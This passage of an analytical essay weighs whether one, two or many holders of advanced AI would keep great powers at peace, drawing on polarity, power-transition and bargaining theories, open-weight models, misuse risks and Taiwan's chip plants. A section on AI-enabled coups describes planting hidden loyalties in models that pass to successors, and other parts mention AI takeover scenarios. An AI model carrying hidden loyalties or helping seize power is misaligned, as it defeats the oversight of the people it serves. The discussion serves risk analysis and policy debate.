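The leader can win even if attacking takes longer than defending, because it starts earlier. If the lag is 20 days and a defence takes 15, any attack that takes less than 35 days succeeds. When these times are uncertain, the model gives the chance of a single winner. If the best estimates are 20 days for the lag, 15 for the defence and 30 for the attack, with independent normal distributions and a standard deviation of 5 days for each, that chance is about 72 per cent. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own examples, the lag is probably months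 while attack and defence take days, and the chance is at least 92 per cent.

The time a system needs to become dangerous cancels out of the inequality because it delays both systems equally. This result seems to contradict Bostrom, but it holds only if the lag stays fixed. When development is slow, a follower has longer to copy the leader's methods or steal its model, so the lag may shrink. The simple model also assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can and that bargaining can't prevent the fight. Both are strong assumptions if the contestants are states.

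Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several superintelligences would be safer than one. They imagine that each has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single system won, humanity's future would depend on those odds, but if there were many, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence in a coalition, as small states do. They concede that people might die as bystanders in a long war among the systems. The comparison also assumes that each system's chance of sharing human values is fairly independent of the others', and systems trained by the same methods may well fail in the same way.

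### Resistance to the leader

Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, called unipolarity the least durable distribution of power. He expected a dominant state to wear itself out by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if it showed restraint, weaker states could not know whether it would continue to, so they would try to restore a balance, though he did not say when.

Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that Waltz's theory assumes at least two great powers and so may not apply to a world with one. They also thought that no state would accept the burden of balancing against one so strong. The first two decades with a single great power mostly supported them. Germany and Japan, which Waltz had expected to become great powers again, remained American allies.

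China's growth has since weakened their case. Peter Toft judged in 2025 that American unipolarity was eroding, though scholars still dispute this. China rose largely through economic growth it would have wanted anyway, so its rise supports Waltz's forecast more than his explanation for it.

*The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* exchange over Brooks and Wohlforth's views, includes the objection that a challenger can influence major international decisions with enough "good enough" technology, even if it lacks the best. By that reasoning, a state that put slightly older AI into every factory and drone might offset a leader's advantage in models. If so, measuring the lead by the best model overstates how dominant the leader is.

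### The leader's own wars

Monteiro accepts that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he is concerned about other wars. The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. To compare periods, he used "great-power years", so two great powers over ten years make twenty. The last row below divides the wars he counted by calendar years instead.

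| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Calendar years per such war | about 4 | about 15 | 5.5 |

Monteiro's explanation is that weak states lose their protectors when there is only one great power. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with one superpower could look to the other for help. Without that option, a small state that distrusts the dominant power may arm itself, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power withdraws from the world instead, wars among the other major powers become possible again.

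Wohlforth praised Monteiro's theory but rejected the claim that unipolarity is not peaceful. He held that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system began, measured by the number of people killed or by a person's risk of dying in organised violence. He thought Monteiro's measures were a convoluted way of pointing to Iraq and Afghanistan. Well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of America's wars in the period came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, which a theory about relations between states does not obviously explain.

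The calendar-year figures support neither man fully. Wars involving a great power were less frequent under one power than under several, but much more frequent than under two. Monteiro acknowledges that twenty-two years is too short to test a structural theory. A low death toll also doesn't show that American dominance produced it, and the political scientist John Mueller (2020) credits a growing aversion to war instead. Monteiro's mechanism still seems relevant to AI, because a leader that tried to stop smaller states from building dangerous systems would be in dispute with governments that had no strong protector.

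### Seizure of power from within

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger of a coup inside the dominant country. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the help of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. AI that can do their work weakens that check.

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup. A head of government could openly replace people with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. An insider could give a model a hidden loyalty, which it might pass on to later models that end up running military equipment. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. A large lead makes the third route easier, because nobody outside the group has a comparable system.

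A defender of dominance can reply that a country may lead the world without concentrating power at home. Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules against AI assistance with coups, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to strong systems. These safeguards would help, but they conflict with the secrecy Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the lead, because each additional auditor or agency with access could leak information.

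### How a leader might reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI made such threats easy. The promise would have to hold even if the country became so strong that today's penalties looked trivial. It would also have to survive changes in who governs and what they want.

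Their model shows why a government can make a large sacrifice to signal restraint without proving that it will hold back. Suppose that attacking to exploit its dominance is worth *V* to an aggressive government, and that it gives up *m* to signal restraint. If it loses *m* whatever it does later, it ends up with *V* − *m* if it attacks and −*m* if it doesn't, so *m* makes no difference to its choice and it attacks after making the gesture. If it loses *m* only when it breaks its promise, it ends up with *V* − *m* if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to attack as long as *m* is at least *V*.

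Because *V* could be enormous, damage to a country's reputation would probably be too small a penalty. Ikenberry's argument has the same problem, since a leader that no longer needs other states' cooperation has much less reason to restrain itself.

The measures Washington could adopt soonest are mostly easy for rivals to see but bind it only loosely. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand consultation before a first strike, or bar the Pentagon from withholding details of AI weapons programmes from most lawmakers. China could read such laws, but it would also know that presidents ordered strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without Congress's prior approval. One earlier war-powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an automated first strike might meet neither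 condition.

Limits on the AI itself could bind more tightly, but rivals would struggle to check them. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into a *model specification*, the document that describes how a model should behave. If the developers published it, a rival could read it, but would also need to know that the model follows it, that nobody has since retrained the model (which takes little compute for anyone with the weights), and that no secret model exists elsewhere. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

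Escrow is probably the easiest of the strong measures to verify. Under this arrangement, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could count the chips and seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. However, the stake would have to be huge, and a dominant United States might retake the chips by force.

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and a mechanism that shuts down important American assets, such as military data centres, if America strikes first. Rivals would have to inspect the weapons and check that there were no unrestricted ones, and either side might fool the sensors. A lock that disables a missile when it crosses a certain border would be simpler to agree on, because it only has to detect the missile's location. Patell and Guest think it very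 unlikely that the United States would accept escrow or these other speculative measures today.

They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, because rivals may doubt that AI can bring dominance, that America will achieve it, and that America would abuse it. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 60 per cent chance that America will achieve it if so, and an 80 per cent chance that America would then abuse it. They would see a 24 per cent chance of being overrun. If they thought being overrun was five times as bad as a preventive war, they would attack if that chance exceeded 20 per cent. Measures that cut their estimate of abuse from 80 to 60 per cent would lower the chance to 18 per cent, which could be enough to prevent an attack. If they thought being overrun was twenty times as bad, they would attack above 5 per cent, and America would have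 to get their estimate of abuse below about 17 per cent.

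## The case that many holders are safer than few

Defenders of two holders and defenders of one both expect additional powers to cause trouble. The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), published the same year as Waltz's case for bipolarity. They called a system stable if no state comes to dominate, most states survive and large-scale war does not break out, so their claim covers both durability and peace.

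### Divided attention and cross-cutting ties

Their argument starts from the fact that a government's attention is limited. If each of *N* powers divides its attention equally among its *N* − 1 rivals, each rival gets 1/(*N* − 1) of it. As *N* grows, that share shrinks and the number of pairs of powers, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, rises.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention available for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
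| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Deutsch and Singer thought that a government moves towards armed conflict with a rival only if it gives that rival some minimum share of its attention. If the minimum were 20 per cent, a government in a world of five powers could give each of its four rivals that much attention, but in a world of eight it could do so for some rivals only by neglecting others.

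They applied the same idea to arms races, which the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had modelled as two states each arming in response to the other. Suppose one power adds 100 missiles, and each rival matches a share of that increase equal to the share of its attention it gives that power. With two powers, the rival adds 100 and the first power answers with 100 more. With five powers that each divide their attention equally, each rival adds only 25, and the first power answers with 25 in total. But the four rivals also respond to one another, so the second round still adds 100 missiles across all five powers. Divided attention therefore makes each rivalry milder but does not necessarily make the whole race smaller. The race shrinks only if governments turn some of the freed attention to something other than arming.

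Extra powers also create what political scientists call *cross-cutting ties*, in which states opposed on one issue may be allies on another. In a world of two camps, by contrast, every dispute sets the same states against each other. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) gives the example of Saudi Arabia and the United States, which disagreed over Israel but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world. Neither could treat the other simply as an enemy. Wayman adds that states can exploit such ties, as the Soviet Union did when it won friends among militant Arab governments by arming them against Israel.

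In Deutsch and Singer's model, a world of many powers also destroys itself eventually, though more slowly than a world of two tight blocs. They hoped that the loosening of the blocs in the 1960s would allow time to find a better basis for order, provided that nuclear weapons did not spread too fast. They also set aside radical changes in weapons, which is a serious limitation if AI turns out to be such a change.

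### More pairs, more wars?

Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. Mearsheimer argued that the same pairs of states created more places for a war to start. Both expected more buck-passing among many powers, with each leaving others to confront a threat.

Whether Mearsheimer or Deutsch and Singer are right about the pairs depends on how quickly the danger in each pair falls as powers divide their attention among more rivals. If the danger of war with two powers is 1, and the danger in a pair is proportional to the attention each side gives the other, the total with *N* powers is *N*/2. It reaches 4 with eight powers, which would make Mearsheimer right. But escalation may require both sides, in which case the danger in a pair depends on the product of their shares of attention. The total is then *N*/(2(*N* − 1)), which falls to about 0.57 with eight powers and would make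 Deutsch and Singer right. Nobody has measured which rule is closer to the truth.

Both rules depend on governments spreading their attention evenly, which they often don't do. Before 1914 Europe's great powers had largely formed two alliances, so each nominally had several rivals but concentrated on the opposing alliance.

Using data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, Wayman measured separately how concentrated power was and how far alliances had split the system into two hostile clusters. In the twentieth century, wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz's theory suggests, but more likely when alliances formed two camps, as Deutsch and Singer's theory suggests. Only the finding about power held up for the nineteenth century. These are correlations over a modest number of wars, so they can't settle the debate, but they suggest that the two sides were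 partly arguing about different things. Applied to AI, they would make two leading states less worrying if other countries could deal with both than if every country had to choose an American or a Chinese supplier.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants many holders for a different reason, which is that he thinks they can defend themselves against whichever one is strongest. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls his programme *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that don't give more power to a central authority. He argues that decentralised societies do well where defence is easy, but that where attack is easy, their members fight until the strongest rules.

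Buterin applied this to AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, and in one of its endings an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He suggests that better indoor air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so a cut that large would bring the number below one and the outbreak would die out. He adds that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

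Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead", and he calls hegemony "a source of risk". His argument depends on the second-strongest AI being close behind the strongest and independent of it. If the strongest systems were on the same side, as they end up in *AI 2027*, people could not rely on the defences those systems designed.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between leader and follower. If everyone's capability doubles each year, a developer that is a year behind always has half the leader's capability. If growth speeds up until capability doubles every three months, a developer that is still a year behind has only a sixteenth.

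Buterin calls his reasoning speculative. He still wants superintelligence to arrive later rather than sooner, and he does not think openness justifies speeding up frontier AI. He would also consider an emergency mechanism to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working. The safeguard is surprisingly centralised for a programme of decentralisation, because any one of the bodies could halt most large-scale AI work.

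### Open weights as a counterweight

A developer can create new holders by releasing an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Some US officials called for restrictions on Chinese models, while Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights. According to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that control of AI by a single company or government would be "very, very bad", although OpenAI keeps its leading models closed.

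Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the fullest case for wide access that August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", because people's values conflict and a single system would have to favour some over others. He argued that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He wants several frontier developers whose models have different values and can check each other. He thinks the most dangerous course is for developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

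The lawyers in this example balance each other because a court decides between them. States have no such court above them, so we can infer little from the example about rivalry between the United States and China. Zuckerberg does not want an even balance between the two countries. He supports export controls to slow foreign developers and says that even a two-month American lead is worth a lot.

He also identifies a serious threat to his position. A self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of electric power. With 1 per cent of the world's computing power, it would then slightly outmatch everyone else combined. He answers that several developers might reach this point at about the same time, and that they should devote most of their computing power to goals set by ordinary users. The first point is a hope about timing, and the second would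 require each developer to hold back computing power that it could use to get ahead.

Critics have questioned whether Zuckerberg's plan would spread power. Jeremy Daly pointed out on his website that billions of people would be using agents that one company supplies, updates and runs on its own machines. "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom," he wrote. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when developers may be unable to control it.

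Open weights partly answer Daly, because the original developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's hardware. After about a year of concentrating on proprietary models, Meta announced an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Publication can also weaken the motive for a race, and in one formal model full publication removes it. But even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. Whoever downloads it still lacks the computing power to train its successor, and open models usually trail the best closed ones. Open release therefore adds many users and perhaps some capable states, but few new builders of the most capable systems.

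### The hopes of middle powers

An open model lets a middle power avoid depending on a foreign company that could cut off access. Its government can run the model on domestic computers and adapt it to local languages or military needs. Some countries already have the kind of edge Segal described. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips use, and the Gulf states offer energy and capital.

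None of this makes a country a third pole. The Netherlands can delay a chip factory, but it can't use that power to get a frontier model, and Segal's doubts about the cost of competing apply to almost every country on the list. Middle powers also had little say when American companies and President Trump agreed on a voluntary safety accord in September 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching "from the sidelines".

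Countries behind the leaders in AI may be able to make the world more peaceful without becoming poles themselves. Wayman describes how states between two camps can offer a meeting place, propose terms that neither side would accept from its enemy, or arbitrate. France provided a meeting place in 1968, when the United States and North Vietnam agreed to meet in Paris. A country that both Washington and Beijing trusted could host inspections of data centres or keep chips in escrow. This seems more realistic than catching up with the leaders, though a country that depends on one of them for its AI will find it harder to win the other's trust.

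### Terrorists and criminals

Wide access also gives AI to people who want to do harm. If 100 million people can use a model that helps to make a biological weapon, and one in ten million of them wants to kill on a large scale, ten would-be mass murderers have it. A developer can close an abuser's account but cannot recall published weights, and users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. In *AI #197* (2026), written in a week when the US government and large technology companies were urging a rapid change of encryption methods, he expected AI to gain more abilities that nobody had foreseen. He thought the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. Such a lead gives defenders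 time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools.

Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more out of the same model. Companies can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and he says Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open models this way after a security incident. He also proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can protect critical systems before release. Here he accepts part of Mowshowitz's point, because defenders would have the model first.

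Zuckerberg's reply is weaker on biology. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a country needs months or years to make vaccines and improve the air in its buildings. He notes that few people have used harmful compounds even though the means have existed for decades, and he would control physical materials first and change course if harmful cases emerged. That is reasonable when the first case is likely to be small, but one involving a contagious disease might be large. Buterin demands more, since he wants the defences built, and he concedes that spreading AI without them leaves a "constant ongoing risk" of catastrophe.

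The misuse objection concerns a different danger from the one Deutsch, Singer and Waltz debated. A terrorist group is not a great power, and its attack could kill thousands of people without changing the balance between the United States and China. Someone could accept that many great powers are safer than two and still oppose publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

The two dangers can still make each other worse. In 1914 a handful of conspirators killed an Austrian archduke, and Europe's alliances turned the murder into a world war. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could also start a war if the victim blamed a rival state. Repeated attacks could also end a world of many holders, because frightened people may accept rule by whoever offers to protect them. Buterin warns that such a protector could stay in charge permanently.

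## The case that a few holders are unstable because leads shift

Waltz, Wohlforth, and Deutsch and Singer disagreed about how many great powers best keep the peace, but all treated the number as important. Other scholars think that major wars come mainly from expected changes in the balance of power. On this view, two, three or five holders of advanced AI could remain at peace while their relative strength stayed the same. The danger would come when one expected to fall behind and did not trust the others with the lead.

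### Rising challengers and declining leaders

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out *power transition theory* in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that industrialisation made countries grow at very different speeds, so a weak country could overtake the leading one within a few decades. The leader had arranged trade, borders and alliances to suit itself and its friends. A challenger that disliked these arrangements would tolerate them while weak but might fight to change them once it was strong. Organski therefore expected peace when one state was clearly ahead and danger when two were nearly equal, whereas Mearsheimer thought equality kept the peace.

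In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers since the 1860s fought major wars with each other only when one was overtaking another. Even then, war broke out in about half the cases. There are few cases, and several come from the same two world wars, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

The theory also doesn't explain why a rising challenger would start a war when it could wait and grow stronger. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the declining state usually starts the war, while it still has a good chance of winning. This is a *preventive war*, which a state begins because it expects to be in a worse position later. Copeland thought a state was most tempted to start one when it had the stronger army but its rival had more people and resources, because it could do little else to stop its decline.

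Germany in 1914 is his best-known case. It had the strongest army in Europe, but its generals feared that Russia, with a much larger population and a rearmament programme due to finish around 1917, would soon be too strong to beat. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had been urging war "sooner rather than later" since 1912. Historians still disagree about how much this fear drove the decisions of July 1914.

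Copeland argued, against Waltz, that a declining state is more likely to attack when there are only two great powers. When there are several, it needs to be much stronger than each of the others before it dares to attack, because it may face a coalition, and even if it wins, the fight may leave it too weak to resist the powers that stayed out. When there are only two, it has one opponent to beat, so it may attack even if it is equal or slightly weaker. One of his examples is Sparta's war against Athens. Waltz valued two-power systems because each side could easily see who threatened it, but knowing who the threat is also makes a preventive war easier to plan.

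The end of the Cold War fits this theory poorly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was one of two great powers, had enormous armed forces and was falling further behind each year, yet it gave up control of Eastern Europe without fighting. The obvious explanation is that a war with the United States would have destroyed it, so a theory of decline also needs to account for how destructive a war would be.

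### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

The American political scientist James Fearon laid the basis for such an account in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, illustrates this with a strong country that has an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. Both would be better off if the weak country handed over 80 per cent of what was in dispute instead of fighting.

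Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information about its strength and a motive to bluff. Or they may face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot commit to not using its future strength. Robert Powell developed the second idea. In 1996 he argued that danger arises when a state's share of the benefits no longer matches its share of the power, whether power is equal or unequal. In 2006 he showed that even perfectly informed states may fight if a large, rapid shift in the balance of power is coming.

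A simple example shows why. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of six periods, and they value later periods as much as the first. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in all the remaining periods, and the war costs each side 0.1 once. Their chances of winning are even today. If the state that expects to decline fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 6 − 0.1 = 2.9.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 from period two. The rival could then expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.4 from a war, so it will accept nothing less in a settlement. That leaves the declining state 0.6 for the last five periods. Even if the declining state gets the whole prize in period one, it gets only 1.6 from peace, so it fights.

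Both states would be better off if they could split the prize evenly throughout, since each would get 3 instead of 2.9. The rival might sincerely promise this today. But from period two onward, it would get only 2.5 from an even split and could get 4.4 by fighting, and no court could hold it to the promise.

| Rival's chance of winning after period one | Cost of war to each side | Decliner's return from fighting now | Most that peace can give it | Can they avoid war? |
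|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | No |
| Jumps to 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Rises by 0.08 a period, reaching 0.9 in period six | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Jumps to 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | Yes |

The two states can still reach a bargain if the shift is small, or if it is large but slow, because the declining state can give up a little more each period. If each side loses *c* by fighting, a sudden jump leads to war only when the rival's later chance of winning is above 0.6 + 0.4*c*. Once *c* reaches 1, no jump is large enough, because that chance cannot exceed 1. Large, fast shifts are therefore dangerous, but the prospect of a very destructive war offsets that danger. Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war, while some people expect advanced AI to bring the largest and fastest shift in history.

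### How large a shift would AI bring?

Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would have a better than even chance of gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Its earlier promises would then reassure nobody. One reader of his essay, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance below 10 per cent. Another expected AI to spread through armies gradually, as computers did, and to look mostly like a harmless commercial product.

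In an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself doubted that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, the shift would be much smaller than Delaney fears.

Governments would have to act on their expectations before anyone knew who was right. Suppose, in the example above, that the declining state is unsure whether its rival's chances will rise to 0.9 or stay at 0.5. It fights if it thinks the rise is more than 35 per cent likely. A government that thinks AI dominance is less likely than not might therefore still see a reason to attack, if it expected war to do little damage.

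A rival's lead can be dangerous even when it is expected to be temporary. In the example, the leader needs only one period of superiority, because the winner of a war keeps the prize afterwards. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust American restraint only until then, but that is when restraint matters most.

AI may also worsen Fearon's other problem, private information, because a rival's progress is hard to judge from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a country might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Both sides could then go to war believing they had good reason to expect victory.

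On the other hand, China's leaders may not expect such a shift. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing towards it. This lowers the danger now but offers less protection later, because one impressive American system could change Chinese leaders' minds faster than China could catch up.

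### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop human-level AI before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to expect an attack on whoever seems to be winning it.

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument. If the United States must race because a Chinese superintelligence would be intolerable, then China must find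 an American one just as intolerable, and it has strong reason to stop the American project before it is finished.

They consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or China might believe it could win, and so keep racing and have less need to attack. That requires a close race, which the United States might lose.

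A government that cares about survival should also fear that attacking a nuclear power could bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might hope to avoid escalation by limiting its attack, whether it used hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. If it could destroy enough data centres and chip plants to remove the American lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to certain subjection.

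Their argument is effective against anyone who says the United States must win at all costs and can do so safely. It is weaker as a prediction of war, because they never claim the two assumptions are true. Few governments seem certain that superintelligence would make its owner dominant, and if China attacked without being sure, it would bring on an immediate disaster to avoid a possible one.

### Would a state attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI?

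In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash assessed three scenarios in which human-level AI might tempt a state to attack, and concluded that war was unlikely in all of them. Patell and Guest put this at the low end of the range of estimates and the view of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

In a version of their paper titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash weigh four factors: the character of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power quickly, and expect whichever country gets there first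 to keep its lead. The first three factors also matter in Powell's bargaining theory. The fourth probably matters because leaders who expect to fight eventually don't count the cost of war as a reason to wait.

An attack might well fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage for deterrence, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of that plan, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

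Even so, Rendall and colleagues do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over a feared shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. But the missile crisis ended in a bargain in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. A similar bargain over AI would be harder to verify, because American aircraft could photograph the missiles as they left, but nobody could be sure that China had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

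The disagreement depends partly on how likely leaders think a limited attack is to escalate. In the six-period example, with the rival's chances about to jump to 0.9, the declining state attacks only if it expects losses from the attack of less than 0.75. Suppose that nuclear war would mean a loss of 20 for each side and that attacking carries no other losses. A 4 per cent chance of escalation gives an expected loss of 0.8, which is enough to deter the attack. A 3 per cent chance gives 0.6, and the state attacks. No government can estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so a leader who feels sure of keeping the fighting limited might attack even though a nuclear war would be enormously destructive.

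Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else's. This fits Copeland's theory, since a monopolist whose rivals are catching up is a leader in decline. It would also know from experience what it stood to lose, and it could attack with better weapons than its victim. Anyone who favours a single dominant holder because nobody would dare challenge it therefore has to consider what that holder would do if a challenger appeared. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them to keep it, which is encouraging, but this is only one case.

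### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is the most likely place for these pressures to lead to war. Rendall and colleagues note that the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. China claims Taiwan as its territory. Since its defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, the United States has officially left open whether it would defend the island, but American and Chinese forces both prepare for a war there.

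The objections to bombing data centres in the United States or China are weaker for chip plants in Taiwan. Taiwan has only a few advanced plants, and an attack on them would not hit the homeland of a nuclear power. China might not need to attack them, because a blockade could stop shipments, and Beijing could present it as a dispute over sovereignty unrelated to AI.

American AI developers train their models largely on chips made in Taiwan, while US export controls limit which of these chips Chinese developers can buy. China's AI developers would therefore lose less than America's if the Taiwanese plants stopped production. This gives Washington a reason to let China buy some advanced chips, so that Beijing has a stake in keeping the plants open. The United States has loosened its controls several times, such as by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.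 But each chip sold also helps China narrow the gap, which matters more to critics of the sales.

A blockade would stop new chips from arriving but would leave those already installed untouched. An American company months away from superintelligence could probably build it with the chips it had. If the company were many years away, a blockade could slow it down, but a slow shift also gives the two governments time to bargain. AI is therefore unlikely to start a war over Taiwan by itself. More plausibly, a crisis would begin over something else, such as a Taiwanese election or a collision at sea, and each government would find it harder to back down because it thought the future of AI was at stake. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an AI race could tip a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into war.

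### Rushing instead of attacking

A government that dares not attack its rival can still try to avoid second place by deploying its own AI before it is safe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this choice for two players who race to deploy human-level AI. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the loss that each player suffers if it causes a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy can expect

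*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other can expect

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large that loss is. But the first player expects to gain only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because players in it rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off.

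Suppose the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe would cost each player 100. The suicide region then covers values of a safe system from 20 to 120. If a safe system is worth 60, the first player expects to lose 30 and the second expects to lose 50, so each would rather be first. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 extends the region to 1,020 without making either player more cautious. Tan argues that the cost of catastrophe also cancels out with more than two players. If so, changing the number of holders would not remove the problem.

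The incentive to race grows if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player in this example thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 50, it prefers to go first even when the prize is worth almost nothing. Fear of catastrophe now makes it hurry, because it believes a more careless developer would otherwise go first.

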